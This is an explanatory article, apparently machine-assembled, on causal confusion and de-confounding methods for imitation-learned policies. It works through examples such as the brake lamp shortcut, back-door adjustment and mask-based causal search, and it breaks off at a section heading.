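# Causal intervention and de-confounding as training methods for robust learned policies

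## What is a spurious correlation in a policy, and what does causal reasoning add?

Causal intervention and de-confounding are ways to train policies that keep working when their surroundings change. A policy is a function, usually a neural network, that maps what an agent observes to what it does. For example, it might map camera images to steering commands, or a picture of a table and a written instruction to the movements of a robot arm. Many policies learn by imitation. In behavioural cloning, the simplest kind of imitation learning, an expert performs the task while a computer records each observation and the expert's action. Supervised learning then fits the network to predict the action from the observation.

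Fitting a policy to expert demonstrations does not distinguish what led the expert to act from what merely accompanied the action. De Haan, Jayaraman and Levine (2019), in *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning*, give the example of a network that learns to drive from images that include the dashboard, where a lamp comes on whenever the driver brakes. The lamp predicts braking very well in the recordings, so the network learns to brake when the lamp is on. This rule fails on the road, where no expert presses the pedal first to turn on the lamp. An identical network trained on the same images with the dashboard masked out drives well, although it has less information.

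In this example, the lamp is a nuisance variable, an observed input that correlates with the expert's action but does not cause it. The link between the lamp and braking is a spurious correlation, a statistical link between a cue and the right action that holds in the training data but not when conditions change. "Brake when the lamp is on" is a shortcut, a decision rule that a model learns from a spurious correlation. Causal confusion is the resulting failure, in which a policy mistakes a correlate of the expert's action for its cause.

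Some of these correlations exist in the world, and others come from how people collect data. The survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) illustrates both with photographs of birds. Waterbirds appear near water more often than landbirds do, so a classifier can use the background to tell them apart. If one photographer happened to sign only the waterbird pictures, the signature would also predict the label, but only in that collection. Whether a correlation counts as spurious also depends on the task, since the background would be the right cue for classifying habitats. The survey attributes shortcut learning partly to the training objective, which specifies the correct answer but not the evidence to use. Even when better evidence is present, a network tends to pick up whichever cue is easier to learn or less noisy. A lamp is an easier cue than a pedestrian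 because it is a bright patch in a fixed place, while pedestrians vary in shape and position and can be half hidden.

### Why low error on held-out data is not enough

The usual check in supervised learning is to keep some recordings out of training and measure the prediction error on them. This is a fair test of in-distribution performance, where conditions match the training data, but a poor test of out-of-distribution performance, where they differ. A policy that relies on the lamp as a shortcut passes this check because held-out recordings of the same driver in the same car contain the same lamp, which predicts braking there just as well.

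A policy also changes its own inputs, which can cause errors even where there is no shortcut. If a car drifts towards the kerb, the next image shows a view that the expert's recordings hardly contain, and a further error becomes more likely. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) gives the classic bound. A policy that errs with probability ε on the expert's states can make as many as T²ε mistakes over T steps, because the first mistake can happen at any step and lead to mistakes at every later step. With an error rate of 1% and a task of 100 steps, the bound is 100 mistakes, the most possible. If the policy's actions did not affect its inputs, the expected number would be one. The paper's remedy, DAgger, runs the learned policy, collects the expert's actions for the situations it reaches, and adds them to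 the training data.

Later theoretical results are more pessimistic for robots, whose actions are continuous quantities such as joint angles. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) proves that errors can grow exponentially with the length of the task, however easy the underlying prediction problem is, and that longer demonstrations do not help. *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?* (2026) gives a rate of 2^H for a task of H steps. Predicting k actions at a time lowers this to the order of (k+1)^(H/k), if the policy fits the expert well over the whole chunk. For chunks of ten, the growth per step falls from a factor of 2 to about 1.27. These are all worst-case results. In *Feedback in Imitation Learning*, Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues (2021) found that plain behavioural cloning did very well on the benchmarks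 commonly used at the time, and took this as a sign that the benchmarks were too easy.

A policy with low held-out error can still fail on a real robot. *Does Validation Loss Predict Real-Robot Success?* (Cowling, 2026) compared held-out error with the results of 930 runs of a low-cost arm that had to pick up a green ball and drop it in a basket. The policy with the lowest held-out error succeeded in 3 of 110 runs, and in 96% of its runs the arm never left its rest position. The demonstrations began with an idle stretch before the operator moved. In those frames the correct action was to hold still, so the arm being at rest became a good predictor that it should stay at rest. When Cowling cut the idle stretch from the training data, matched policies went from 2 successes in 40 runs to 34 in 70, an improvement that held-out error had not predicted.

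The case resembles the brake lamp example, but not exactly, because the room was dimmer than during the recordings. In brighter light, the original policy started moving in 16 of 50 runs instead of 2. Cowling also scored the policies over different numbers of future steps, which favors those with short horizons. But two policies with the same horizon had almost equal errors (4.98 and 5.11) and succeeded in 38% and 73% of runs. These results all come from one task on one robot arm.

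Those two policies were vision-language-action models (VLAs), robot policies built on a pretrained vision-language model that turn images and an instruction into movements. In *VLA Adaptation with Real and Simulated Data*, Kripner and Straka (2026) fine-tuned one of them to move a chess king between named squares and tested each version in 1,000 simulated trials. With 100 demonstrations, the held-out loss was lowest after about 2,000 training updates, when the success rate was zero. By the end of training, the loss had more than doubled and the success rate had risen to 10%. The experiment does not isolate a shortcut, but it shows that held-out error can be misleading for reasons unrelated to causation, so a gap between held-out error and success is not enough to diagnose causal confusion.

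Researchers therefore judge policies by running them, most often in simulation. LIBERO is a widely used set of simulated robot manipulation tasks, and later variants alter the scenes or instructions.

### Causal graphs

Predicting which correlations will survive a change requires some account of how the data arose. The standard form for this account is a causal graph, a diagram without loops that has a node for each variable and an arrow from each cause to its direct effects. Two variables can correlate because one causes the other or because of how a third variable, Z, connects to them.

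If Z causes both X and Y, it is a confounder, and X and Y correlate even when neither affects the other. In the car example, the confounder is the pedestrian, who causes the driver to brake now and also caused the braking a moment ago that lit the lamp. The correlation between the lamp and braking disappears if we look only at moments when a pedestrian is present, or only at moments when none is.

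A mediator lies on the path from cause to effect. The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) gives the example of graduate admissions at Berkeley in 1973, when the university admitted 44% of the men who applied and about 35% of the women. In four of the six largest departments, women had the higher admission rate. One plausible reading is that gender influenced the choice of department, and the department influenced the chance of admission. If so, comparing men and women within each department removes the part of gender's influence that runs through that choice, which is appropriate only for some questions.

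A collider is a common effect of X and Y. It creates no correlation between them until someone selects data based on it. For example, two unrelated diseases can each put a person in hospital. Among hospital patients, having one disease makes the other less likely, because a patient without the first must have been admitted for another reason, which may be the second. Robot datasets can have the same selection effect. Engineers often keep only the successful demonstrations, and success depends on both how hard the scene was and how carefully the operator moved. In the remaining data, hard scenes and careful movements occur together more often than in the full set of attempts.

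### Seeing and doing

An intervention, written do(X = x), sets the variable X to the value x from outside and so cuts the influence of its usual causes. On the graph, this deletes only the arrows that point into X. *Causal Machine Learning* (Kaddour, Lynch and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of an espresso machine with a pressure gauge. A reading of zero on a working gauge is good evidence that the boiler has no pressure. Somebody who breaks the gauge and forces the needle to zero doesn't change the pressure and learns nothing about it from the reading. In symbols, P(pressure | do(reading)) = P(pressure), which differs from P(pressure | reading).

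It is often possible to calculate the result of an intervention without carrying it out. Take the graph in which Z causes both X and Y, and X may also cause Y. The joint probability is a product with one factor for each variable given its causes:

P(x, y, z) = P(z) · P(x | z) · P(y | x, z)

To find what *observing* x implies about y, sum over z and divide by P(x). By Bayes' rule, P(z) · P(x | z) / P(x) is P(z | x), which gives

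P(y | x) = Σ_z P(y | x, z) · P(z | x)

For the *intervention*, go back to the product. The factor P(x | z) described how Z used to determine X. That mechanism no longer operates, so the factor drops out, while the other two stay as they were. Summing over z gives

P(y | do(x)) = Σ_z P(y | x, z) · P(z)

This is the back-door formula, and using it is called back-door adjustment. The name refers to the path X ← Z → Y, which starts with an arrow into X and can make X and Y correlate even if neither affects the other.

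The formulas differ only in their weights. The observational formula weights each case z by how common it is among the examples with this x, while the interventional formula weights it by how common it is overall. Cho (2024) points out in *A Brief Introduction to Causal Inference in Machine Learning* that the ratio of the first weight to the second is P(x | z) / P(x). The observational formula therefore overcounts exactly those cases in which x was more likely than usual. If X does not depend on Z, the ratio is 1 and the two formulas give the same answer, which is why experimenters randomise treatments.

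### The brake lamp in numbers

Suppose that a pedestrian is in the road in 20% of recorded moments and that the driver brakes in those moments and no others. The lamp shows whether the driver was already braking an instant before. It is lit in 90% of the moments with a pedestrian, most of whom have been in view for a while, and in 5% of the rest, when a pedestrian has only just left. In 1,000 moments this gives:

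| | Lamp lit | Lamp off | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian, driver brakes | 180 | 20 | 200 |
| No pedestrian, driver does not brake | 40 | 760 | 800 |
| Total | 220 | 780 | 1,000 |

A pedestrian is present in 180 of the 220 moments when the lamp is lit, so P(brake | lamp lit) = 180/220, or about 0.82. When the lamp is off, the probability of braking is 20/780, or about 0.03. From the correlation alone, the lamp appears to strongly influence braking.

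Now suppose that a mechanic rewires the lamp so that it stays on. Pedestrians still turn up 20% of the time, and the driver still brakes for them and for nothing else. The back-door formula gives

P(brake | do(lamp lit)) = 1 × 0.20 + 0 × 0.80 = 0.20

and the sum for do(lamp off) is the same. The lamp has no effect on the driver.

The table also shows why a policy might learn the shortcut. A policy that brakes exactly when the lamp is lit agrees with the driver in 180 + 760 = 940 of the 1,000 moments, and it would score about 94% on held-out recordings too. But when that policy drives the car, the lamp responds to the policy's own braking. If the lamp is off at the start, the policy never brakes, the lamp never comes on, and the car stops for none of the 200 pedestrians.

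The adjustment shows that the lamp should get no weight, but the policy still has to use the pedestrian to decide when to brake. A car that braked at random with probability 0.20 would avoid confounding but be useless. A network with both inputs and unlimited, varied data would learn to rely on the pedestrian through ordinary supervised learning, since the driver's action depends on the pedestrian in both columns of the table. Spencer and colleagues make the general point that behavioural cloning converges on the expert's behaviour when the data include every relevant variable and cover every situation. Causal reasoning helps in the more common case, where examples that separate the lamp from the pedestrian are rare (60 in 1,000 here) or the pedestrian is hard to see.

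### When the formula holds

The back-door formula gives the effect of an intervention only if the causal graph is correct, and data alone do not determine the graph. *Causal inference is not just a statistics problem* (2023) includes two simulated datasets in which a third variable has a correlation of about 0.8 with the outcome. The analyst should adjust for this variable in the dataset where it is a confounder, but not in the one where it is a collider, because adjusting for a collider introduces an error. Telling the two cases apart requires knowing how the data arose. *Causal Inference Meets Deep Learning* gives the formal rule that Z, the set of variables to adjust for, must contain no effects of X and must block every path between X and Y that begins with an arrow into X.

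Z must also be in the data. If nobody recorded whether a pedestrian was there, the table above would contain only the misleading totals. Liu, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Reasoning Meets Visual Representation Learning*, regard this as the main obstacle for images, where confounders are numerous, hard to separate and hard to name in advance. Some methods try to get around it with a confounder dictionary, a stored table of feature vectors, one for each supposed confounder value. The network averages over these vectors during training. The sum can have the right form even if the vectors don't represent a real common cause.

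Finally, every combination of x and z has to occur. Statisticians call this positivity, and *Toward New Directions in Human Biology* distinguishes combinations that are impossible from those that are missing by chance. Suppose the lamp had been lit in every moment with a pedestrian and in no others. The formula would then require the rate at which the driver brakes when the lamp is lit and the road is empty, which would be zero divided by zero. A neural network would still return a number for that case, but the number would reflect how the network extrapolates and contain no evidence about the driver. This seriously limits imitation learning, because the most dangerous cues are the ones that almost always accompany the right action.

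Many machine-learning papers use "confounder" for any unwanted cue, a habit that *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* documents and advises against. In the strict sense, the confounder in the car example is the pedestrian, on whom the policy should rely. A paper using the looser sense would call the lamp the confounder and try to remove it. The two usages lead to different calculations. Averaging over whether a pedestrian is present gives the effect of the lamp, but averaging over whether the lamp is lit is not a back-door adjustment for the effect of the pedestrian, because the lamp is one of the pedestrian's effects and the rule for choosing Z excludes it.

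## Why do policies trained by imitation mistake effects for causes?

The brake lamp is one instance of a common pattern in imitation learning. An agent's actions change what it observes next, so each observation contains traces of the previous action. Braking, for example, lights the lamp, slows the car and changes the next camera image. Experts also tend to continue what they are doing, so a driver who is braking now will usually still be braking a tenth of a second later. A trace of the last action therefore predicts the next one well, even if the trace has no influence on the expert.

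The trace stops being useful when the policy takes control. In the recordings, the expert had a reason for the last action, such as a pedestrian, and the trace was indirect evidence that the reason still applied. When the policy drives, the trace shows only the policy's own last action. If the policy brakes by mistake, the lit lamp leads it to brake again.

*Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (Wen, Lin et al., 2020) describes the same loop at a traffic light. Suppose a driver brakes for the first 60 frames of a recording and presses the throttle for the remaining 40. A policy that repeats the previous action is wrong only in the frame where the driver sets off. That error barely affects the training loss, but on the road the policy would wait at the light forever.

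### The same network with and without the last action

De Haan and colleagues tested whether such traces do harm by training identical networks on the same demonstrations with different inputs. They used MountainCar, where a weak car has to rock its way out of a valley; Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot; and the Atari games Pong, Enduro and UpNDown. In MountainCar and Hopper, one policy received the expert's previous action as an extra input, and the other received random noise instead. In the Atari games, one policy received screen images with a small number added to encode the previous action, and the other received the ordinary images.

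All the policies predicted the expert's actions almost perfectly on held-out data. The rewards of policies that did not see the previous action approached the expert's as the number of demonstrations grew. Policies that saw it needed many more demonstrations to earn the same reward, or never did. In Pong, the policy that saw the previous action had lower held-out error but earned less reward. In MountainCar, the previous action is a strong cue even though the expert ignores it. It carries 0.654 bits of information about the expert's current action, compared with 0.377 and 0.707 bits for the two state variables the expert uses.

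These experiments isolate the effect of the extra input, but the researchers added it by hand. For a more natural case, they reproduce a result from *Monocular Plan View Networks for Autonomous Driving* (2019), in which Wang, Devin and colleagues trained policies to drive in the video game Grand Theft Auto V. The result compares two policies that saw the road from above, one of which also received the car's past positions.

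| | Held-out perplexity (lower is better) | Distance driven | Interventions | Collisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With history | 0.834 | 144.92 | 2.94 ± 1.79 | 6.49 ± 5.72 |
| Without history | 0.989 | 268.95 | 1.30 ± 0.78 | 3.38 ± 2.55 |

The policy with history predicted the expert better but drove little more than half as far. The ranges for interventions and collisions overlap, so those columns are weaker evidence. De Haan and colleagues interpret the result as causal confusion, though Wang and colleagues had not. Including the car's past path reveals its earlier actions, but it also makes the input larger and less familiar once the car leaves the expert's route, and the comparison cannot separate the two effects.

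### Cars that do not restart and robots that repeat themselves

*Exploring the Limitations of Behavior Cloning for Autonomous Driving* (Codevilla et al., 2019) describes a more specific failure, in which a car stops and often fails to start again. The network drove in the simulator CARLA from a single camera image and the car's current speed, which it needs to judge whether to accelerate or brake. In the recordings, a stationary car, for example at a red light, nearly always stays stationary in the next instant, so the network learns to associate zero speed with no throttle. The paper calls this the inertia problem and counts it whenever a car stands still, without using the throttle, for at least eight seconds before time runs out.

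More data made the problem worse in an unfamiliar town with unfamiliar weather. On empty streets there, the success rate fell from 90.67% to 55.33% when the training data grew from 10 to 100 hours, and the share of runs that timed out rose from 4% to 42%. The success rate fell even though Codevilla and colleagues had also trained the network to predict the car's speed from the image, to reduce its reliance on the measured speed. In the training town, success hardly changed, and in the new town with familiar weather it rose from 66% to 72.33%. Codevilla and colleagues attribute the decline to a lack of variety in the data, because most of the extra hours showed the same few simple behaviours.

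The number of standstills alone is a poor measure of whether inertia has been fixed. *Causal Imitative Model for Autonomous Driving* (Samsami, Salehkaleybar and colleagues, 2021) points out that a policy can avoid standstills by accelerating more, which leads to more collisions, and therefore adds the two failure rates together. Inertia also occurs outside driving. Cowling's robot arm, which stayed at rest after training on demonstrations that began with idle frames, seems to be an example.

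Wen and colleagues tested directly whether policies copy their past actions. They expected copying when the expert's successive actions correlate strongly and the policy can infer past actions from its input. They took six control tasks in the physics simulator MuJoCo, removed the velocities from the observations, and gave each policy two successive frames, from which it could estimate the missing velocities but also recover the last action. They then fitted a small network to predict each action from the nine before it. In all six tasks, the prediction error was lower for the cloned policy's actions than for the expert's, by a factor of about 3 in HalfCheetah, a running robot, and nearly 40 in Humanoid. Some cloned policies never got the HalfCheetah robot moving.

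This measurement does not prove copying, because a network that smooths over random variation in the expert's behaviour would also act more predictably than the expert. Two other results support the copying explanation. Across the six tasks, the policies whose actions had become most predictable tended to earn the smallest share of the expert's reward. Rewards also rose in all six tasks when the researchers trained the networks to discard information about the previous action, using an adversarial objective discussed later with others of its kind.

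Adding a second frame of history raised the average reward in five of the six tasks. In HalfCheetah, the reward rose from −38 to 820, compared with 1,336 for the expert. The policies needed the second frame because the expert had seen velocities that a single frame does not show, but copying limited how much they gained from it.

### When the policy cannot see the cause

In the brake lamp example, the pedestrian is visible through the windscreen, but the policy relies on the wrong part of the image. If the driver had seen the pedestrian through a side window that the camera does not cover, the policy could see the lamp but not the pedestrian. Braking exactly when the lamp is lit would then be the most accurate rule available to it, and training on more recordings would not change that.

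When the cause is visible, the recordings contain the information needed to reject the shortcut, even if only rarely, but they may lack it when the cause is hidden. *Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding* (Shao, Kleine Buening and Kwiatkowska, 2025) distinguishes hidden information that the expert knows from noise that neither the expert nor the learner sees. In its airline pricing example, the staff who set profit margins know about seasons and events that the dataset omits, while fluctuating operating costs, unknown even to the staff at the time, also affect the final price. A policy cloned from this history treats some of the noise as the expert's intention, and more data does not remove this bias. A separate section covers methods for hidden confounders.

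A policy can also go wrong by inferring a hidden fact from its own actions. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch et al., 2021) calls this self-delusion and illustrates it with two boxes, one containing a prize and the other a frog. An expert knows which box holds the prize and always opens that one. A sequence model is trained on many such episodes, which record the box the expert opens and what is inside, but not what the expert knew. When the model is only predicting these episodes, it is right to infer from the expert's choice of box 1 that the prize is in box 1.

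If the same model has to choose, it picks a box at random, because the expert chose each one half the time. It then applies the rule that it learned from the expert and predicts a prize with certainty, whichever box it picked. The correct probability is one half. The model's choice is an intervention, so it carries no information about the prize's location. Back-door adjustment gives

P(prize | do(box 1)) = 1 × 0.5 + 0 × 0.5 = 0.5

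The error persists over repeated choices, even when the results contradict it. Ortega and colleagues simulate a slot machine with five arms, one of which pays out with probability 0.75 and the others with probability 0.25. The expert knows the best arm and pulls it 60% of the time and each of the others 10% of the time. Suppose that an imitator starts with a belief of 20% in each arm, happens to pull arm 3, and wins nothing. If it treats the pull as though the expert had made it, the weights are:

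- arm 3 is the best: 0.2 × 0.6 × 0.25 = 0.03
- one of the other four is: 4 × 0.2 × 0.1 × 0.75 = 0.06

The losing pull has raised the imitator's belief in arm 3 to 0.03/0.09, or 33%. Treating the pull as an intervention removes the factors 0.6 and 0.1, and the belief instead falls to about 8%. In the paper's runs of 20 pulls, imitators that counted their own actions as evidence settled mostly on a wrong arm in two of three cases. Those that treated their actions as interventions were pulling the best arm by the end in all three.

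The same argument applies to language models trained to predict text. In human writing, a statement about today's menu is evidence of what the writer knew. If a model makes up such a statement, it is no longer evidence of anything, but a pure predictor still continues the text as if it were true. Ortega and colleagues illustrate this with an imagined conversation, not an experiment, and they expect the effect to be small when the other observations largely determine the hidden facts.

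Self-delusion differs from the lamp shortcut because the model's predictions about the expert are correct. The mistake is applying them to actions the expert did not take.

### Causal error or covariate shift?

Spencer and colleagues doubt that most reported failures need a causal explanation. They attribute these failures to covariate shift, a change in how often each input occurs while the right action for each input stays the same. The shift becomes severe because the policy's actions affect its later inputs, as with the car that drifts towards the kerb.

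Spencer and colleagues object that the inputs in de Haan and colleagues' 2019 experiments were not confounded. An input s and an action a are confounded only if P(a | do(s)) differs from P(a | s), and the two are equal here because the policy could see everything the expert acted on. De Haan and colleagues' graph does contain a common cause, the previous state and action, but these are in the data. Since cloning succeeds when nothing is hidden and the data are unlimited and varied, Spencer and colleagues conclude that the failures came from too little data or from networks that could not represent the expert. They accept that a hidden confounder would cause failure even with infinite data.

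If the problem is a shift in inputs, reweighting the recordings should correct it. In the brake lamp table, a policy that brakes only when the lamp is lit makes 60 errors in 1,000 recorded moments, missing 20 pedestrians and braking 40 times on an empty road. When this policy drives, starting with the lamp off, it never brakes, so the lamp stays off. It then meets a pedestrian with the lamp off in 200 moments per 1,000 instead of 20. Recorded examples of that situation therefore get a weight of 200/20 = 10, and examples with the lamp lit get a weight of zero. The weighted number of errors is 20 × 10 = 200, so the shortcut now looks far worse than braking for pedestrians. Estimating the weights requires a simulator, to find out which situations the policy meets, but no further help from the expert. The weights have to change as the policy changes, so training alternates between updating the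 policy and re-estimating the weights.

Whether reweighting the expert's data works depends on which situations the expert visited. Each situation's weight is how often the policy reaches it divided by how often the expert did. Let C be the largest weight. Over a task of T steps with an error rate of ε, plain cloning makes at most TCε or T²ε mistakes, whichever is smaller. With T = 100, ε = 1% and C = 10, the bound is 10 mistakes. Accurate reweighting lowers it to one, if the weighted error rate is also 1%. If the policy reaches a situation the expert never visited, C is infinite, and training requires an expert who can answer new questions. Spencer and colleagues prove these bounds but report no experiments with their reweighting method.

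Much of the disagreement is about what to do when positivity fails, for example when no recording shows a pedestrian with the lamp off. De Haan and colleagues would identify which inputs cause the expert's actions, while Spencer and colleagues would have the expert demonstrate or label the missing situation. Reweighting cannot help if the pedestrian is outside the camera's view, because the lamp is then the only input, and the expert usually did not brake when the lamp was off, whatever weight those moments receive.

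### Which predictions have held

The diagnoses lead to different expectations about three common remedies.

| Diagnosis | More recordings | More history | A simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortcut with a visible cause (de Haan and colleagues) | Help slowly, since examples that separate cause and trace are rare | Hurts if it reveals past actions | Helps, because acting shows which inputs matter |
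| Hidden cause (Ortega and colleagues) | Do not remove the error | Helps if the policy does not count its own actions as evidence | Not enough without new answers from the expert |
| Covariate shift (Spencer and colleagues) | Enough if they cover every situation and the network can represent the expert | Harmless with enough varied data | Enough if the expert visited every situation the policy reaches |

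The driving results suggest that more recordings alone will not solve the problem. They do not refute Spencer and colleagues, whose claim requires the data to cover every situation, because the added hours contributed little variety. Spencer and colleagues' own experiments on MountainCar support their claim. With 25 demonstrations, adding the previous action as an input raised the average score from −107.8 to −105.4, where higher is better and the expert scored −99.6. Their results on other tasks are less clear. The average fell from 5,349 to 4,451 for Walker2d, a two-legged robot, and from 3,353 to 2,919 for the four-legged Ant, with large variation between runs. They did not report this comparison for Hopper, where de Haan and colleagues had also found harm.

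Park and Levine (2026), in *Behavioral Cloning Mystery*, built a simulated robot benchmark in which a script produces demonstrations with several properties of human ones, such as smooth movements along narrow paths. Policies given the previous 24 states as well as the current one fitted the demonstrations better but could perform worse on the task. Neither a shortage of demonstrations nor overfitting can explain this, because the script is fast enough to supply new data throughout training.

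The result contradicts the view that enough data makes history harmless, unless "enough" also means wide coverage. The script follows narrow paths, so most mistakes never appear in the demonstrations, however many there are. Park and Levine leave open whether the policy copies its last action or a larger input simply makes unfamiliar situations more likely. The script also varies its route, speed and grasp at random, and the policy cannot observe these choices in advance, so the hidden-cause problem may also be partly present in the experiment.

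Two other results from the same benchmark narrow the possible explanations. In the first, policies received the same information, but with some inputs scaled up or down. Their errors on the demonstrations were almost identical, yet their success differed substantially, so a policy can generalise badly without any added nuisance variable. In the second, error measured in the states that the policy itself reached tracked success better than error on the demonstrations did, as the covariate-shift account would suggest.

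The other result shows that accumulating errors are only part of the problem. On a block-moving task, a policy that chose every action from the current state almost always failed, while one that committed to 25 actions at a time did well. But a policy that acted on a state from zero to nine steps earlier, with the delay chosen at random, also did well. It made a new decision at every step, so it had as many chances to add errors as the first policy. Part of the difficulty seems to be that the demonstrator's actions depend on an ongoing plan, which the current state does not fully reveal.

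Evidence from simulators is older and favours Spencer and colleagues' view that a fix need not identify causes. De Haan and colleagues tried generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), which runs the policy in the environment and trains it until its behaviour resembles the demonstrations. On Hopper, GAIL learned about equally well with and without the previous action in the input. But it needed about 1,500 episodes, and on the Atari games it did no better than chance. DAgger, which queries the expert about the situations the policy reaches, also overcame the harm from including the previous action, but it needed hundreds of queries on MountainCar and tens of thousands on Hopper.

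## Can a policy find the true causes by intervening?

DAgger and GAIL overcome the harm from past actions by collecting new experience and retraining the whole policy on it. De Haan and colleagues proposed using new experience only to decide which inputs the policy should see.

They first checked whether the recordings alone could show which inputs cause the expert's action. The PC algorithm, a standard way to infer a causal graph from recorded data, removes the arrow from an input to the action if the input adds no information about the action once we know their common causes, which in imitation learning are the previous state and action. On MountainCar, each of the three inputs is informative on its own, but given the previous state and action, none adds more than 0.027 bits about the expert's action, so the algorithm would remove all three arrows. It fails because the simulated physics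 is deterministic, so the car's position and velocity add no information once the previous state and action are known.

### One network, many causal graphs

With n inputs, there are 2^n possible answers to the question of which ones cause the expert's action. De Haan and colleagues write each answer as a mask G, a list of ones and zeros that shows or hides each input. They train one network to act under all of the masks:

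π_G(x) = f(x ⊙ G, G)

Here x ⊙ G is the list of inputs with the hidden ones set to zero. The network also receives the mask G, because a hidden input would otherwise look the same as one whose value is zero. Each training step draws masks at random and fits the network to the expert's actions. This produces a single network that contains 2^n policies, each predicting the expert's actions from a different set of inputs.

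The demonstrations cannot show which policy to use, because one that sees the lamp may fit them as well as one that does not. The policies have to be tried out. Suppose that a car has three inputs, which report whether there is a pedestrian, a red light and a lit brake lamp. A test drive contains six pedestrians and four red lights, and the return is the number of these for which the car stops. With invented but plausible returns, the eight masks might score as follows:

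| Visible inputs | Return |
|---|---|
| None | 0 |
| Lamp | 0 |
| Red light | 4 |
| Red light, lamp | 1 |
| Pedestrian | 6 |
| Pedestrian, lamp | 2 |
| Pedestrian, red light | 10 |
| All three | 3 |

Eight masks are few enough to try them all and keep the best. Thirty inputs would give more than a billion, so de Haan and colleagues fit a linear score, with one weight per input, to the returns seen so far. If each mask in the table has had one drive, an input's weight is the average return when it is visible minus the average when it is hidden:

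- pedestrian: 5.25 − 1.25 = 4
- red light: 4.5 − 2 = 2.5
- lamp: 1.5 − 5 = −3.5

The search starts with all weights at zero, so every mask is equally likely. It then repeatedly draws a mask, runs the corresponding policy for one episode, records the return and refits the weights. An input with weight w is visible in the next draw with probability 1/(1 + e^(−w/τ)), where a larger τ makes the draws more random. With τ = 1, the weights above give 98% for the pedestrian, 92% for the red light and 3% for the lamp. At the end, the search keeps the inputs with positive weights.

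The linear score saves many trials, but it assumes each input helps or harms by about the same amount whichever other inputs are visible. An input that harms most policies but helps only the best one would get a negative weight, and the search would discard it.

Another version of the search needs an expert but no reward. It runs a mixture of the masked policies, finds the states in which they disagree most, and asks the expert what to do there. It then scores each mask by how well its policy predicts the expert's answers. In the car example, the policies disagree sharply when a pedestrian is in the road and the lamp is off. A few answers of "brake" there greatly lower the score of any mask whose policy relies on the lamp.

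### How this compares with DAgger and dropout

DAgger also produces interventional data, because the learner's actions, rather than the expert's, determine the traces in each observation. If the lamp rule from the brake lamp table drives for 1,000 moments with the lamp initially off, 200 of those moments have a pedestrian and an unlit lamp, and the expert labels them "brake". Adding these 1,000 moments to the original 1,000 raises the lamp rule's error rate from 6% to 13%, while the pedestrian rule still makes no errors. As the learner improves, its braking will again make the lamp correlate with pedestrians, but the earlier examples stay in the training set.

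DAgger uses the expert's answers to retrain the policy, whereas the mask search uses them only to choose among existing policies. On MountainCar and Hopper, the mask search got more reward than DAgger from the same small number of queries, far fewer than DAgger needs to do well. After tens of episodes, the search by running policies came close to the reward of a policy that was never given the previous action, and de Haan and colleagues confirmed that this search had selected the true causes in both tasks.

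They also tested dropout, which trains the policy with the same random masking but gives it every input after training. Dropout needs no new experience. It helped on MountainCar and Hopper, though clearly less than the search did, and of the three Atari games it helped only on UpNDown. Random masking makes a network less likely to depend on any single input, but it does not identify which inputs the network should not rely on.

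Intervening by running policies raised rewards in all three Atari games, and in Pong and UpNDown it matched the policy trained without the previous action. Querying the expert did not work in these games. De Haan and colleagues suggest that agreement with the expert is an imperfect proxy for reward, which makes sense in a game where many disagreements don't affect the score and a few lose the point.

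### What the search takes for granted

A mask can remove a nuisance variable only if some input contains that variable and nothing else. To test how much this matters, de Haan and colleagues applied a random rotation to the three MountainCar inputs, so that each new input mixed all of the old ones. The rotation lowered the score from −137 to −145 after 30 episodes, and from −140 to −165 after 20 expert queries.

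Pixels are mixed in the same way, since no single pixel represents the pedestrian. For the Atari games, the researchers first trained a β-VAE, a network that compresses an image into a short list of numbers and whose training encourages each number to track a separate factor. They used 30 numbers for Pong and Enduro and 50 for UpNDown. The compression itself reduced the reward somewhat, even without a nuisance variable. In Pong, it separated the factors well enough. When the researchers randomized the numbers that the search had rejected and rebuilt the image, the digit showing the previous action changed, while the ball and paddles stayed in place.

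The trials must also be safe. The search can only identify bad policies by running them, and in the car example two of the eight policies never stop for a pedestrian or a red light. Asking an expert does not avoid this, because the masked policies still have to drive to reach the informative states. A simulator would avoid the danger, but it must reproduce the correlation in question.

Masking is also limited because a mask can only keep an input or drop it. In Codevilla and colleagues' driving experiments, the car's speed reflected past actions, but the driver also needed to know it. Keeping speed as an input brings back the inertia problem, but masking it removes a real cause. The method suits nuisance variables like the lamp, which the expert didn't need.

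### Choosing only how each episode starts

In *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning*, Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues (2023) intervene once per demonstration, by setting the state the expert starts from. Their method does not use trial runs, rewards or expert queries.

The start of a drive is useful because later on, shared history makes nearly everything correlate with everything else. If the experimenter places the pedestrian at random before the drive begins, the pedestrian's position cannot depend on whatever determined whether the lamp was lit. For each observed factor, the algorithm looks for a variable in the initial state that correlates with both that factor and one of the expert's next few actions. If it finds none, it masks the factor. The pedestrian's position correlates with the driver's braking but not with the lamp at the first moment, so the algorithm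 masks the lamp.

Pfrommer and colleagues prove that, with unlimited demonstrations, the algorithm does not mask a true cause. The proof assumes that the causal graph stays the same over time, that the expert responds only to features of the underlying state and does so within a fixed number of steps, and that the probability distributions are smooth. It also requires starting states that cover every possibility. They also prove that the algorithm still masks every nuisance variable it would have masked without randomised starting states, and that in some systems randomising them lets it mask more.

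The test is guaranteed to keep the true causes, but it can also keep variables that are not causes. For example, it would keep a pedestrian's shadow, because the shadow and the driver's actions both correlate with the pedestrian's position. Keeping the shadow is safer than removing a true cause, since the policy still has everything it needs, but the policy might learn to use the shadow as a shortcut.

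The experiments used two simulated tasks, balancing a pole on a cart and reaching for a target with a two-jointed arm. In each, a coloured mark in the corner of the image showed the expert's previous action. Masking performed far better than plain cloning on both tasks. On the cart task, it came close to a policy trained on images from which the researchers had erased the mark by hand. On the arm task, a gap remained, which the researchers attribute to imperfect separation of the factors. Their method also requires access to the true state variables at the start and an expert willing to begin from any state. These conditions are easier to meet in a laboratory than on a road.

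### Using the exceptions already in the data

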